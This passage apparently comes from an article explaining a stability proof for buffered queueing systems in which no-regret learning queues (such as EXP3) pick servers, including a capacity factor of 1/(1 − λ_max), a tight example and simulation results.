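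For a single queue, the general condition is also less precise than the earlier guarantee. It reduces to λ < s/(1 + s), where s is the total service rate, which is the earlier formula with rates in place of odds. For the servers with μ = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it guarantees stability only up to λ = 0.474, while the true threshold for no-regret learners is 0.606. The two conditions nearly agree when every server is slow, because the odds are then close to the rates.

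### A proof through the least busy server

The 2025 proof split its cases at half of the steps, which limited arrival rates to 1/2. The new proof has no fixed dividing line. It uses a long window of W steps and lets b be the share of those steps in which the least busy server has a packet. Two things follow if we ignore the small effects of regret and chance.

The first concerns the longest queue. The least busy server was free in (1 − b)W steps and would have accepted a packet from any queue in each of them. A queue with packets throughout the window and no regret must therefore have placed at least (1 − b)W packets. It received at most about λ_max W, so its length changed by at most

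(λ_max + b − 1)W.

The second concerns the total backlog. Every other server was busy at least as often as the least busy one, so together they cleared at least b × (total service rate) × W packets, and the total backlog changed by at most

(total arrival rate − b × total service rate)W.

When b is large, the servers clear many packets but the longest queue may grow. When b is small, the longest queue shrinks but the total backlog may grow. Palma Foster and Tardos combine the two in the potential function

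Φ = N + μM,

where N is the total backlog, M is the length of the longest queue and μ, here without a subscript, is the total service rate. This weight makes b cancel out. Whatever the value of b, the potential changes by at most

(total arrival rate − (1 − λ_max) × total service rate)W,

which is negative exactly when the condition holds.

For example, take two queues with arrival rates 0.3 and 0.2 and three servers with μ = 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Total service is 0.8, so the capacity factor is 1.6, and the theorem requires more than 1.43. In a window of 10,000 steps, the changes are at most:

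| Least busy server has a packet in | Total backlog | Longest queue | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of steps | −2,200 | +2,000 | −600 |
| 50% of steps | +1,000 | −2,000 | −600 |
| 20% of steps | +3,400 | −5,000 | −600 |

The argument about the longest queue must allow for a different queue being the longest at the end of the window. Suppose the longest queue starts with at least 3W packets. It can lose at most W of them, so whichever queue is longest at the end has at least 2W. That queue gained at most W during the window, so it started with at least W and never ran out.

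The new proof uses regret only for a queue that had packets in every step, so it avoids the difficulty with sometimes empty queues that had raised the factor from 2 to 3. As before, the queues need neither timestamps nor priorities.

The full proof allows for some regret and some unusually heavy arrivals at each queue, and for rare windows in which these exceed their limits. If the windows are long enough, Φ still falls on average whenever it is at least 3(n + μ)W, where n is the number of queues. Φ never changes by more than (n + μ)W over one window, so Pemantle and Rosenthal's theorem applies and the expected backlog stays bounded.

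The bound is far too large to predict delays. In the example, each queue's regret must stay below about 0.9 per cent of the steps in all but 0.2 per cent of windows. If the queues restarted EXP3.P in every window, its regret bound would guarantee this only for windows of more than 20 million steps. The proof would then establish a downward drift only when more than 100 million packets were waiting. These figures come from the proof technique and are of little use for estimating queue lengths in practice.

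### An example that needs all of this capacity

To show that no smaller factor is enough, Palma Foster and Tardos use a single queue with arrival rate λ and m equal servers with

μ = λ/((1 − λ)m + λ).

The odds add up to λ/(1 − λ), so a queue that chooses servers uniformly at random places exactly λ packets per step. This queue has no regret, but it can't place packets faster than they arrive. As m grows, total service approaches λ/(1 − λ), which is 1/(1 − λ) times the arrival rate. At λ = 1/2, this is the 2025 example that showed a factor of 2 was needed.

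With λ = 0.9 and 1,000 servers, each server has μ = 0.0089 and the capacity factor is 9.9. Random choice still fails, although a queue that visited the servers in turn would place more than 99.9 per cent of its packets at the first attempt. The next table shows the factor that a single queue needs when it faces a very large number of equal, slow servers:

| Arrival rate | Random choice | Servers in turn |
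|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.56 |

A controller that could observe which buffers were empty would need a factor only slightly above 1. So part of the factor of 10 comes from not observing the buffers, but most comes from choosing at random instead of in turn.

A rough calculation shows why the busiest queue determines the factor. If there are many slow servers and all queues choose among them at random, the share of full buffers is the total arrival rate divided by the total service rate. An attempt succeeds with probability one minus that share, and the busiest queue can keep up only if this probability is above λ_max. Rearranging gives the condition in the theorem.

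If 99 queues each have λ = 0.01, a total service rate slightly above 1 is enough. Adding one queue with λ = 0.9 raises the total arrival rate from 0.99 to 1.89, but it raises the required service rate to 18.9. A quiet queue can tolerate many rejections for each packet it receives, whereas a queue with λ = 0.9 must succeed in nine attempts out of ten. In a real network, splitting the traffic of one very busy queue between several senders might be cheaper than adding servers for all the queues.

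### Simulations of a single EXP3 queue

The odds rule describes the worst a no-regret learner could do. Palma Foster and Tardos also ran EXP3 on a single queue to see how a standard algorithm performs. They ran no new simulations with several queues, so the factor 1/(1 − λ_max) rests on the proof, although the 2025 simulations of competing queues are consistent with it.

In the first test, the queue always had packets to send. The test ran for 10⁸ steps on the three servers with μ = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with an exploration rate of 0.0001. EXP3 placed 0.6062 packets per step, almost exactly the guaranteed minimum of 0.60625. Its probabilities quickly approached the odds rule and then fluctuated around it. Their distance from the rule, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, mostly stayed between 0.0001 and 0.01. The probabilities averaged over the whole run ended about 0.0005 from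 the rule.

EXP3 therefore performed about as badly here as a no-regret learner can. This fits its design, because it keeps no record of when it last used each server and so can't learn to wait for one to become free. The ten-step pattern would have placed about 11 per cent more packets.

A second test used seven servers: one with μ = 0.5, three with 0.33, two with 0.25 and one with 0.1. The guarantee for these is 0.765, and the upper limit for any policy is 0.924. EXP3 again approached the odds rule, and its average probabilities ended about 0.001 away. The proof shows that if a no-regret learner's probabilities settle, they settle at the odds rule. It does not show that EXP3's probabilities will settle, which was only observed in these two systems.

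In the other simulations, packets arrived at random, at rates 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015 below the guarantee. For the three servers, these rates are between 0.591 and 0.601, so without buffers the queue would have been unstable even if it had known the best server. Palma Foster and Tardos ran each of the six combinations of servers and arrival rates 1,000 times for 100,000 steps.

In all six, the average backlog rose sharply, then fell gradually and levelled off. When the arrival rate was closer to the guarantee, the backlog rose higher, took longer to settle and stayed higher afterwards. Krishnasamy and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall without buffers, where the gap between the arrival rate and the best server's rate had the same effect.

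The queue took longer to settle with seven servers than with three, probably because it had more servers to learn about. But the final backlogs were similar at the same distance from the guarantee, even though the queue with seven servers received about 0.16 more packets per step. Once the queue has learned, its average backlog seems to depend mainly on that distance and much less on the arrival rate.
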